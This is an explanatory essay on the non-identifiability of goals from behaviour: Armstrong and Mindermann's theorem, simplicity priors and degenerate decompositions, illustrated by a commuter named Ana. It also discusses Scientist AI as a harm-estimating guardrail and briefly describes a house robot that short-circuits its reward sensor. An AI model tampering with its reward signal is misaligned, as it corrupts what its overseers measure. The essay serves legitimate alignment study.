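# Whether behaviour reveals goals, and what the goals in a world model's descriptions of agents mean

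## Goals, planning and models that predict people

Goal attribution is the practice of explaining and predicting what people do by saying what they want. It nearly always includes a judgement about how well they pursue it. For example, we might say that a man who botches his tax form wants the refund but is careless with forms. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers do this formally. The AI researchers want machines to infer people's goals from their behaviour and then act on those goals. But the same behaviour fits several combinations of goal and competence, some of which have opposite goals. If a model predicts a person accurately using a description of her goal and how well she plans, is there a fact about which goal is the right one?

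Ana's bus goes at 8:15, and she leaves home at 8:10. She often misses it and arrives late at work, where every day starts with a meeting. She may want to be on time and misjudge how long the walk takes, or she may know how long it takes and want to miss the meeting. A colleague could ask her, but her answer would be more behaviour to explain, and if she were avoiding the meeting, she would have good reason to blame the walk.

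### What an agent wants and how it plans

The vocabulary for stating the problem precisely comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation, including what it says. Ana's policy covers her ordinary mornings, what she would do if the meeting moved to noon, and what she would say if her boss complained. Real observers see only part of a person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows all of it and has perfect knowledge of the surroundings, so watching the person longer would teach the observer nothing. Any remaining doubt about the person's goal therefore can't come from a lack of data.

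A reward function expresses a goal as numbers, giving each action in each situation a value. If Ana wants to catch the bus, a caught bus could count as 1 and a missed one as 0. Suppose she catches it on 95% of mornings when she leaves at 8:00 and on 60% when she leaves at 8:10. Leaving at 8:00 is then worth 0.95 on average, and leaving at 8:10 is worth 0.60.

A planner is the function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's skill, biases and errors. If two commuters care equally about punctuality, but one checks the timetable and the other trusts her sense of time, they have the same reward function and different planners. False beliefs about the length of a walk are also part of the planner. The planner also determines what a person would do if she had any other goal.

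Written out, the relation is planner(reward) = policy, or

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

A decomposition of a policy is any planner and reward function that together produce it. One decomposition of Ana's lateness in the mornings is that she wants to be on time but misjudges how long the walk takes. Another is that she wants to be late and plans it well.

Regret is the value lost, by a given reward function, through not acting in the best way. Someone who wants a cheap flight and books a week too late has a regret equal to the difference in fares. In symbols, the regret of a policy $\pi$ in situation $s$ is

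$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s),$$

where $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards under its policy, and $V^*_R(s)$ is what it could expect under the best one. For Ana, taking each morning by itself, the two accounts come out like this:

| What Ana wants | Value of leaving at 8:00 | Value of leaving at 8:10 | How she plans | Regret per morning |
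|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch the bus | 0.95 | 0.60 | Believes 8:10 is as safe as 8:00, and stays at home when options look equal | 0.35 |
| To miss the bus | −0.95 | −0.60 | Picks the option with the higher value | 0 |

In both rows, Ana leaves at 8:10. Her habit makes her miss about 70 buses over 200 working days, which is a loss if she wants to catch the bus but not if she wants to miss it. So whether Ana is making a mistake depends on which decomposition one accepts.

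Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, much as one might guess a friend's tastes from what he orders in restaurants. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well. Armstrong and Mindermann mention cases where inferring the reward function is more useful than copying the person's policy, such as when a machine has to outperform people, cope with new surroundings or be intelligible to its users. For example, if Ana wants to catch a bus but leaves too late, a machine that copied her would also miss it, whereas one that had correctly inferred her goal would get her out of the door at 8:00.

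But this inference needs an assumption about the planner. The usual one is that people pick the best action, or pick it most of the time and slip at random. Ana's slip, if it is one, is the same every morning, so it doesn't look random. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without any assumption about the planner, a policy is compatible with every reward function.

### A preference for short explanations

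When several explanations fit the facts, scientists tend to choose the simplest. Making that a rule requires a measure of simplicity. The most general one available is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A page filled with the letter A has a very short description, while a page of random letters usually has none much shorter than the page itself.

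A simplicity prior is a starting probability that halves with every extra bit of description length. The penalty builds up fast. An explanation that needs 10 more bits than its rival starts out with

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

of the rival's probability, which is about a thousandfold handicap for roughly the information in ten coin tosses. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, do this same sum for a theory of the world that has a hidden agenda written into it, to argue that such a theory would start far behind an honest one.

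Evidence can overcome a prior disadvantage of this size. In Bayesian reasoning, the probability of an explanation after the evidence is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that explanation. If each of ten mornings was twice as probable under the longer explanation as under the shorter one, the longer one gains a factor of $2^{10}$ and the two become equally probable. Evidence can't change the odds between two decompositions of one policy, because both yield that policy and so make identical predictions. Those odds stay where the prior set them, however much behaviour is observed.

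### Models with a slot for the goal

A world model is a model that explains and predicts observations, which here include what people do and say. Doing this mostly involves latent variables, quantities that the model infers but never observes directly. For example, someone who sees wet grass infers rain, but has to weigh that against the chance that a neighbour ran the sprinkler. What a person wants is also latent, but we can't check it directly, as we usually can with the sprinkler.

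There are two very different ways for a world model to predict a person. Say the question is whether Ana will accept a job across town. A detailed simulation would follow her thinking as it happens, the memories and moods and half-finished arguments, perhaps down to the neurons, and read off the decision at the end. A coarse agent model is a short description by goals, beliefs and rationality: she wants a shorter commute, she believes that the new office is nearby, and she plans roughly well. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system in this style is the intentional stance.)

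Only the coarse model has an explicit variable for a goal. Its parts are agent variables, which are latent variables that stand for an agent's goal, belief or degree of rationality, and one can change each separately. Replacing "a shorter commute" with "a higher salary" may reverse the prediction about the job. In the simulation, if Ana has a goal, it is somewhere in the pattern of simulated activity, and a person would have to interpret that pattern to find it, much as they would have to interpret Ana herself.

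The explicit slot has a drawback, though. Because the person is only assumed to plan "roughly well", a modeller can often keep a doubtful goal by changing the account of how the person plans to cover whatever the goal doesn't explain.

A predictor with limited computing power has good reason to use coarse models. Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting how large molecules behave from the equations of quantum physics takes too much computation, and that chemistry works better because its approximations take less. Their example is about molecules, but simulating a commuter neuron by neuron seems no more feasible.

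### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposed world model that is supposed to have no goals of its own. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing it as a safer alternative to AI agents. It is meant to explain everything people observe, from the motion of particles to the behaviour of humans and AI systems (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *The Scientist AI*). Its central component, the Predictor, takes in a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a probability of 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The prior favours short causal theories. Most text enters the training data as a record that somebody said something, so the system treats an expressed wish as evidence about the speaker rather than something to imitate.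 Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting agents from being one, and counts statements about preferences, such as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", among those the system can handle.

The main reason to read goals out of such a system is its intended use as a guardrail that checks the actions another AI proposes. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action leads to harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Some harms can be assessed without considering anyone's goals, including those of the victims. In LawZero's worked example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure will work and a 30% chance that releasing that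 estimate will cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

Other harms consist in working against what someone wants. An AI assistant might propose to book Ana a taxi for 8:00 every morning. This helps her if she wants to be on time, but if she has been dodging the meeting, it defeats her purpose and she pays the fare. Fornasiere and colleagues give "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" as a sample query for a guardrail. The guardrail can't answer that query here without a value in the slot for Ana's goal, and if the value has the wrong sign, its answer will be wrong.

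Bengio and colleagues leave it to the designers to specify the harmful event, which they call a difficult normative question and do not resolve. If the designers define that event as acting against what a person wants, they rely on the system's agent variables meaning what they take them to mean. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest barring members of the public from asking about the behaviour of agents, so the public might never see these variables. Those relying on the goals would then mostly be operators and the guardrail itself.

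### Two senses of "actual goal"

The question of whether the goal in the slot is Ana's actual goal has two meanings, and the answer can depend on which is meant.

One question, about mechanism, is what quantity guides the agent's own choice process. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate it with a hand of poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his were stronger. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. For this one hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice calls. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when the chance is below one half, she is trying to lose to him. Her action is the same in both cases, but the process that produced it differs.

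The other question is which goal people would judge her to have if they knew her circumstances and had thought about it. Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition "reasonable" when it agrees with human judgements about rationality. In this sense, the intended decomposition is the one that people would accept as a fair account of the agent's goals and errors.

The two questions get the same answer for Alice, as they often do in ordinary life, but their answers can differ. Suppose Ana leaves home when she has finished her coffee, and neither the bus nor the meeting affects her choice process at that moment. Even knowing this, her friends would probably still say that she wants to get to work on time and is bad at getting out of the house. Someone predicting what she will do on the morning the coffee machine breaks should go by the coffee, but most people would think her friends' description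 is a better guide to whether the 8:00 taxi is a kindness.

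## Why behaviour cannot separate goals from planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the agent's whole policy. The observer also knows which situations can arise, what the agent can do in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation, but does not know the rewards.

A policy here assigns one action to each situation, and a situation can include everything that has happened so far. Someone who eats cake on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday can therefore be following a single policy, because having eaten cake the day before makes Tuesday a different situation. Behaviour that looks random can be handled in a similar way. *Learning human preferences*, a blog post about ways of studying an agent, uses the term "black-box knowledge" for knowing an agent's whole policy but not how the agent arrives at its actions.

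Real observers often have to guess what an agent will do in conditions they have never seen it in. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions remain possible when the observer is unsure how the agent models the world. That observer could in principle wait for the new conditions and watch what the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every condition, so further observation would add nothing.

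### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ for every reward function. Then $p$ produces $\pi$ from $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann call $p$ the indifferent planner.

A second part of the theorem concerns planners. By definition, the policy $\pi$ rules out a planner only if no reward function would lead that planner to produce $\pi$. This excludes very few planners.

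### Ana and the cake

Ana eats cake when it is on the table and leaves it when it is in the cupboard. Suppose these are the only two situations, they are equally common, and what she does one evening doesn't affect the next. A reward function then consists of four numbers, one for eating the cake and one for leaving it in each situation. By Theorem 1, any four numbers fit what she does.

Most of them are implausible, but at least two make sense. On one reading, Ana wants cake (eating it is worth +1 and leaving it is worth 0), but she considers only what she can see. She eats the cake when it is on the table and doesn't think of it when it is in the cupboard. On the other reading, she wants to avoid cake (eating it is worth −1 and leaving it is worth 0), but she gives in when she can see it. She eats the cake on the table against her own wishes and leaves it alone when it is in the cupboard.

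Neither of these planners is the indifferent one from the proof. Each would make Ana behave differently if she had the other goal:

| How Ana plans | If she wants cake (+1) | If she wants to avoid cake (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only what she can see | Eats it from the table, leaves it in the cupboard | Never eats it |
| Gives in to what she can see, and otherwise plans well | Always eats it | Eats it from the table, leaves it in the cupboard |

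Ana's behaviour rules out two of the four combinations, because she neither always eats the cake nor always leaves it. But the goals in the remaining two are opposite.

The table also shows why the difficulty is easy to overlook, because if we knew either Ana's goal or how she plans, we could infer the other from her behaviour. One evening with cake on the table would reveal that she wants it if we already knew that she considers only what she can see, or that she gives in to temptation if we already knew that she wants to avoid cake. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's goal in most situations, so people who study animals can often use behaviour to work out what an animal believes. With language models, researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. The paper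 adds that several attributions of belief may predict behaviour equally well, with perhaps no fact about which is right.

Regret doesn't separate the two readings of Ana either. If she wants cake, she loses nothing when it is on the table and 1 when it is in the cupboard, since she could have fetched it. If she wants to avoid cake, she loses 1 when it is on the table and nothing when it is in the cupboard. Either way the average is

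$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

per evening. The two readings agree on how often Ana goes wrong and disagree about which evenings those are. An observer who hoped to choose the reading that makes her look more competent would find a tie.

### What a helper stands to lose

Rival theories with identical predictions are usually harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another blog post, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but an engineer would get the same answers from either. With theories about an agent's goals, the choice matters a great deal if somebody wants to act on those goals.

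Suppose a household robot can either serve Ana cake, which she then eats, or lock the cake away so that she can't. It should serve the cake every evening if she wants cake, and lock it away every evening if she wants to avoid it. If the robot acts confidently on the wrong goal, she loses 1 per evening. She loses only 0.5 through her own habits, so the robot would do less harm by leaving the cake where it is.

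The robot could also hedge by serving the cake with probability $q$. Ana then loses $1-q$ on average if she wants cake and $q$ if she wants to avoid it. These two losses add up to 1, so the larger one is at least 0.5. The robot keeps the larger loss as small as possible by tossing a coin, in which case Ana loses 0.5 on average under either reading.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, while working on a different problem, that of an agent whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, that reading may be false and the robot ought to be baking cakes, or it may be correct and the reading for cakes false. The robot gets the same readings in both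 cases, so it cannot learn which case it is in, however much experience it has.

Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over by treating a person's behaviour as a distorted signal of what would be best for her. The planner does the distorting. In their notation, for any policy $\pi$ that a helper might follow from a situation $s$,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s).$$

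The left side is the most that the helper's policy could lose under any goal the person might have. The right side is half the most that any policy could lose under any goal. Even the best possible helper's worst case is therefore at least half as bad as the worst possible helper's.

The proof pairs each goal with its reverse, as with Ana. Whatever a policy earns under $R$, it earns the negative of that under $-R$. When we add the two regrets, the policy's own earnings cancel:

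$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R + V^*_{-R} + V^{\pi}_R = V^*_R + V^*_{-R}.$$

The best score under $-R$ is the worst score under $R$ with its sign changed. The sum is therefore the gap between the best and the worst that anyone could do under $R$, which is the largest regret possible for that goal. At least one of the two regrets must be half of it or more. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap gives the bound. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so their reverse of $R$ is $1-R$, but the steps are the same.)

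Two opposite goals are enough for this, so the bound doesn't depend on including bizarre goals among the possibilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later thesis with a related theorem, gives an example with two states, where the true goal might be to occupy either one. No policy has a better worst case than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under each goal.

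The bound concerns the worst case, however, and most people would act on what they thought probable. If the robot were 99% sure that Ana wants cake, serving it would cost her only 0.01 per evening on average. The trouble is where the 99% would come from. To learn about a goal from behaviour, one needs the probability of that behaviour given the goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this depends on how probable each planner is:

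$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on Ana's goal and considers only the two planners in the table. It assumes that, whatever people want, overlooking the cupboard is three times as common as giving in to temptation. After seeing what Ana does, it should put the odds that she wants cake at 3 to 1. If it had assumed instead that giving in to temptation was three times as common, it should put those odds at 1 to 3. Ana does the same thing in both cases, but the robot serves the cake in the first and locks it away in the second.

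### Watching longer, and asking her

Testing Ana in more situations may not settle what she wants. Someone could mention that there is cake in the cupboard. If she fetches it, she may have wanted cake all along and forgotten about it, or the mention of cake may tempt her just as the sight of it does. If she stays in her chair, she may be avoiding cake, or she may give little thought to anything that isn't in front of her, even when reminded.

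The theorem covers the full set of tests, because the policy includes Ana's response to each one. After enough tests, some of these stories would seem strained and most people would give them up, but they would be relying on a judgement about which planners are plausible.

Observing an agent in more situations does help when the observer knows that the agent chooses the best actions for its goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that further experiments can reduce from ambiguity that exists because one goal can be written in several equivalent ways. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, which arises when the agent may be making mistakes. They consider it worse because observing the agent in many tasks may not remove it.

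As with her lateness for work, asking Ana only produces more behaviour to explain. If she says that she wishes she ate less cake, she may be reporting her goal honestly, or she may love eating cake and say this only because she is in front of colleagues. Taking her at her word means assuming that her planner leads her to speak truthfully about her goals. That is often a good assumption, but we can't establish it from her words alone.

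*Normative assumptions*, a blog post, objects to training a system to recognise when people are lying or deceiving themselves, because people would have to label the training statements as true or false. If people other than Ana do the labelling, the system relies on their opinions, including their biases, to judge what she says about herself. Labels could still make the system more accurate by ordinary standards, but they would do so by bringing in somebody's judgement of when people can be believed.

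A reader's comment on that post applies the same thought to the "money pump", a standard demonstration of irrationality. In a money pump, someone accepts a series of trades that each look good to her, and ends up back where she started but with less money. She may have made a mistake, or she may enjoy trading and have spent the money on entertainment. We reject the second explanation for most people because of what we already believe people care about, and that belief isn't in the record of her trades.

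### An agent with three buttons

Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes an agent so simple that, unlike Ana, it leaves little room for a hidden fact that would settle the matter. The agent can press either of two buttons, 0 and 1, and an outsider controls a third button, X. The agent's entire program is to start by pressing 0, switch to its other button each time the outsider presses X, and shut down after a large number of turns.

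Three descriptions fit every press the agent will ever make. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X interferes with it, as forced brain surgery would. It may want to press button 1, in which case the first press of X frees it from a constraint, such as a social duty. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing, in which case the agent does what it wants throughout.

One commenter replied that the puzzle leaves out biology. If the agent were a living thing and pressing X lowered its evolutionary fitness, that would be a reason to say that X had damaged it. This might be a sensible way to tell injury from a change of taste in animals. But it relies on an added rule that lost fitness marks a malfunction, and that rule would oddly imply that people who use contraception are malfunctioning.

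An agent this simple may well have no goal, and all three descriptions may be make-believe. But planners and reward functions can describe its behaviour as easily as they describe Ana's, so the fact that a goal fits some behaviour is no evidence that whatever produced it has a goal.

### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He argued that premises about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be the case unless they include a premise about "ought". For example, to conclude from the fact that a drug causes pain that nobody should take it, one also needs the premise that pain is bad. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the "is" is a person's behaviour, the "ought" is her reward function, and the missing premise is an assumption about her planner.

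The comparison fits one sense of "goal" better than the other. Calling Ana's evening at the table a mistake means judging her behaviour by a standard, and a complete list of what she does doesn't include that standard. A robot that serves her the cake or locks it away for her sake needs a standard too. But "Ana wants cake" can also be a claim about what causes her choices, and in that sense the goal is a further "is". Her behaviour doesn't reveal this cause because different processes can produce the same behaviour, just as the two programs for Alice's poker hand led to the same call by different routes. This is the ordinary gap between what we can observe and what causes it. The theorem holds for both senses, since it concerns only which pairs fit the behaviour. Whether another kind of evidence could close the gap may depend on which sense is meant.

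### Is the proof too easy?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial, so it is fair to ask how much it can show. The indifferent planner is hardly a theory of how anyone plans. If Ana would behave the same way whatever she wanted, calling one of those things her goal seems pointless. The objection is that every goal will obviously fit if such explanations are allowed.

A reader of Armstrong's post questioned why it matters that we need assumptions to infer goals from behaviour, since there are plenty of natural ones to choose from. That morning the reader had made a sandwich with a kitchen knife, although it would have been just as easy to use the knife on themselves. This one event seems enough to rule out the interpretation that the reader wants the reverse of whatever they do, and a large collection of such examples would rule out many more interpretations.

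Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many goals, including the odd ones in the post. But he denied that the remaining goals would all be safe to act on, because many of them would still be wrong, and he thought the constraints would be harder to state than they look. The reader was not convinced. They disagree about how much sensible assumptions can narrow down the possible goals, and Theorem 1 doesn't settle this because it covers only the case where no such assumptions have been made.

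The objection is right about the indifferent planner. To show that behaviour leaves real doubt about someone's goal, a critic should offer a competing account that a reasonable person could believe. Ana's two readings meet that standard, since people do forget what is in the cupboard and do give in to what is on the table. Her behaviour therefore fits opposite goals even if we consider only ordinary planners. But her world has only two situations, so the example doesn't show that the same would be true of a person whose whole life we had watched.

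It is also not always obvious which explanations are absurd. A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day. We might say that she would rather not drink it and is making a mistake, which many coffee drinkers would accept about themselves. Someone who has never touched heroin would probably behave as though she wanted it if she tried it, so we might say that she wants heroin and is making a mistake by avoiding it. The two explanations have much the same form. Nearly everyone would reject the second, for good reason, but they would be relying on an opinion about whether her actual behaviour or her behaviour after trying heroin better shows what she wants.

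The theorem shows that any procedure for inferring goals from behaviour relies on an assumption about the planner, even if its designers never wrote that assumption down. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from this result and proposes training on tasks whose rewards people already know or can label, so that the system learns from examples how behaviour relates to goals. The theorem doesn't imply that all goals are equally probable, or that people have none. It also doesn't prevent prediction, since anyone who knows Ana's policy can say exactly what she will do with the cake.

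Mathematicians call results of this type "no free lunch" theorems, meaning that no method can be relied on to do well without assumptions. Everitt and colleagues describe their theorem as unsurprising, as do Armstrong and Mindermann. One of the conference reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper found little new in the theorem, since the planner takes the place of the faulty reward signal. The reviewer thought the important contribution was the argument that this theorem, unlike most of its type, still holds when simple explanations are preferred.

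## Which explanations a preference for simplicity selects

Theorem 1 allows any planner, however contrived. The usual way to rule out contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones, and people can hardly do without this preference. In an interview with Filan (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of an evil god who has stayed invisible so far and will turn off the sun tomorrow. This story fits everything anyone has observed, and we reject it because it is needlessly complicated. If preferring simple explanations also ruled out the wrong explanations of what people want, Theorem 1 would matter little in practice.

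Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't select the intended decomposition of an agent's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. They prove that certain absurd decompositions have nearly the shortest descriptions possible. They also argue, without a proof, that the intended decomposition has a longer description, and nearly all the controversy is about this claim.

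### Decompositions that restate the policy

Let $\pi$ be Ana's policy. The indifferent planner from the proof of Theorem 1 outputs $\pi$ for any reward function, so we can pair it with one that gives every action a reward of 0. On this account, Ana wants nothing but still follows $\pi$.

We can also move the whole policy into the reward function. Let $R_\pi$ give 1 to the action that $\pi$ prescribes in each situation and 0 to every other action. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, will always choose the prescribed action and so reproduce $\pi$. Under this explanation, Ana's only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she always achieves it.

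Negating both the reward function and the planner produces another decomposition. The reward function $-R_\pi$ gives −1 to the prescribed action and 0 to the others. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, which is again the prescribed one. On this account, Ana always takes the action she least wants to take.

In symbols, with $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner and $p_g$ for the greedy one,

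$$p_\pi(0) = \pi, \qquad p_g(R_\pi) = \pi, \qquad (-p_g)(-R_\pi) = \pi.$$

The negative of a planner does with $R$ what the original would do with $-R$, so the two minus signs cancel.

These decompositions are degenerate. Anyone who knows the policy can write them down without learning anything more about Ana, and they don't explain her mistakes in any interesting way. Her regret is always zero under the all-zero reward function and under $R_\pi$, while under $-R_\pi$ she loses 1 at every step. They would also be of little use to someone trying to help her. If Ana wanted nothing, no outcome would be better for her than any other, and a helper who believed $-R_\pi$ was her reward function would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do.

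### Why almost nothing is shorter

Running a decomposition's planner on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate decompositions need little more than that program, so they are close to the minimum length.

Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise in their Proposition 7. Suppose the shortest decomposition of Ana's policy is $(p, R)$ and takes $m$ bits. Now write a program that does the following:

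1. It generates $p$ and $R$, which takes $m$ bits.
2. It applies $p$ to $R$ and gets $\pi$.
3. It turns $\pi$ into a planner that ignores its input.
4. It attaches a reward function that is zero everywhere.

Only step 1 depends on Ana. The other steps are generic instructions that would be the same for anybody. If they take at most $c$ bits, and $K$ stands for description length, then

$$m \;\leq\; K(p_\pi, 0) \;\leq\; m + c.$$

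The left inequality holds because $m$ is the shortest length any decomposition of this policy can have. The same recipe works for the greedy version, except that the last steps build $R_\pi$ by comparing each action with the one in $\pi$, and attach the greedy planner. That planner is just a loop over the actions that keeps the best one so far. The double negative needs two more minus signs.

The proof never says what the shortest decomposition is. It could be the intended one, or something nobody has thought of.

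Proposition 8 concerns reversal. If $(p, R)$ produces the policy, then $(-p, -R)$ does too. Adding the signs takes at most $c$ bits, and reversing twice gives back the original, so neither can be much longer than the other:

$$|K(p, R) - K(-p, -R)| \;\leq\; c.$$

So another decomposition, about as long as the intended one, gives Ana exactly the opposite reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable human reward function from its negative.

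### How much the constant can hide

The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of characters. For any two languages, description lengths differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that program can be arbitrarily long. What makes a language reasonable is an old open problem.

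Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by definition. They call a language $c$-reasonable if none of the constructions above, including reversal, lengthens a decomposition by more than $c$ bits, and reasonable if this $c$ seems intuitively low. Proposition 7 follows almost immediately from that definition, so the substantive claim is that ordinary programming languages are reasonable in this sense. That seems a safe assumption, since loops, comparisons and minus signs are short in all of them.

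One of the conference reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft complained that it gave no upper limit for the constant, but still expected the central claim to hold. The size of the constant matters because the number of possible programs doubles with every bit, so if one decomposition is within $c$ bits of the shortest, something like $2^c$ others may be too. For $c = 10$ that is about a thousand, and for $c = 100$ it is more than $10^{30}$.

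The constant matters because decompositions of "comparable complexity" can have very different probabilities. A difference of 20 bits is tiny next to a description millions of bits long, but under the simplicity prior it means odds of about a million to one. Propositions 7 and 8 are therefore consistent with the prior giving one decomposition much more probability than another that is almost as short.

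### Charging for running time

Perhaps the degenerate decompositions do well only because description length ignores how long a program takes to run. To choose an action, the greedy planner with $R_\pi$ computes the reward of every available action, and each of those computations runs the entire policy. With a thousand possible actions, it runs the policy a thousand times, although one run would be enough to determine the action.

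In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that charge for time. One adds the logarithm of the running time $t$ to the combined length $\ell$ of the programs for the planner and the reward function:

$$Kt(p, R) = \min \left[\, \ell(p) + \ell(R) + \log t \,\right].$$

One version of the penalty adds the logarithm of the running time, and the other adds the running time itself. The logarithmic version does little to solve the problem, since a thousandfold slowdown adds only about ten bits. The other version penalises wasted computation much more heavily.

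Neither measure counts against the indifferent planner, which ignores its input and takes about as long as the policy does. For the greedy decomposition and its double negative, the appendix gives the planner the source code of the reward function and not just its values. A slightly modified greedy planner can then check whether that code has the form "1 for whatever this policy does, 0 otherwise". If it does, the planner extracts the policy and runs it once. Otherwise it behaves greedily as before. Penalising running time doesn't remove the indifferent decomposition, and it doesn't remove the other two if planners can read the reward function's code. This is Proposition 10, for which Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

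Other repairs also fail. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the all-zero reward function, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate decompositions, but someone could satisfy that requirement by dividing the possible situations into two groups with a simple rule and using the indifferent planner in one group and the greedy planner in the other. This would spread the complexity between the two parts in whatever proportion the requirement demands. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most people who suggested this requirement wanted to escape the result and had no independent reason to think that goals and planning are equally complex.

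### Is the intended decomposition longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that the intended decomposition isn't even close to the shortest. If it were the shortest, none of this would matter much. They can only argue for the conjecture informally, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable decomposition. Such a definition would nearly solve the whole problem, since a computer could then search for decompositions that satisfied it.

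They first argue that a reasonable decomposition must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Besides recording that anchoring exists, a decomposition has to specify how strong it is for a given person in every situation, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The ease of judging that someone has made a mistake doesn't show that this judgement is simple to program, since social skills also feel easy and are very hard to program.

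They next argue that much of this detail isn't in the policy. People disagree about which behaviour is rational, so anyone who draws up a decomposition has to make choices that the agent's behaviour doesn't settle. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Researchers also asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the standard rules for decisions under risk. They disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey affects what people say about their own values. A decomposition therefore contains information about the culture and personal history of whoever drew it up, as well as about the agent.

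Finally, people have looked for a simple method and failed. Philosophers have studied human rationality for thousands of years. Economists have an explicit method, revealed preference, which infers what people want by assuming that they choose rationally. It often works fairly well, but someone who fails to do something they could have done didn't necessarily want to fail.

### A goal inside the shortest program

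Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that these arguments may show that the intended decomposition is long, but they need to show that it is longer than the shortest program that generates the policy. A human brain is a large, messy network that has learned from a very varied environment, so any program that reproduces a person's behaviour will be long. The intended decomposition could be enormously complicated and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour.

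In that case, the shortest way for the indifferent planner to produce $\pi$ would be to contain Ana's real planner and real reward function and run the one on the other. The degenerate decompositions would all be the intended one plus a wrapper that hides it, so a search from shorter programs to longer ones would find the intended one first. This is compatible with Proposition 7.

The angel version of general relativity works the same way. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes it as a mere pointer to Einstein's theory. Adding angels only makes the explanation longer, so a preference for simplicity correctly rules it out.

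For example, suppose the shortest program for the policy takes $k$ bits, and the wrapper that turns it into a degenerate decomposition takes 100 bits.

| Length of the intended decomposition | Length of the degenerate one | Odds under the simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | $k + 100$ | $2^{100}$ to 1 for the intended one |
| $k + 100$ | $k + 100$ | Even |
| $k + 10{,}000$ | $k + 100$ | $2^{9{,}900}$ to 1 for the degenerate one |

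The first of these ratios is about $10^{30}$, and the last has nearly 3,000 digits. The break-even point is 100 bits, roughly the information in a dozen characters of plain text, and nobody can estimate the description length of a person nearly that accurately.

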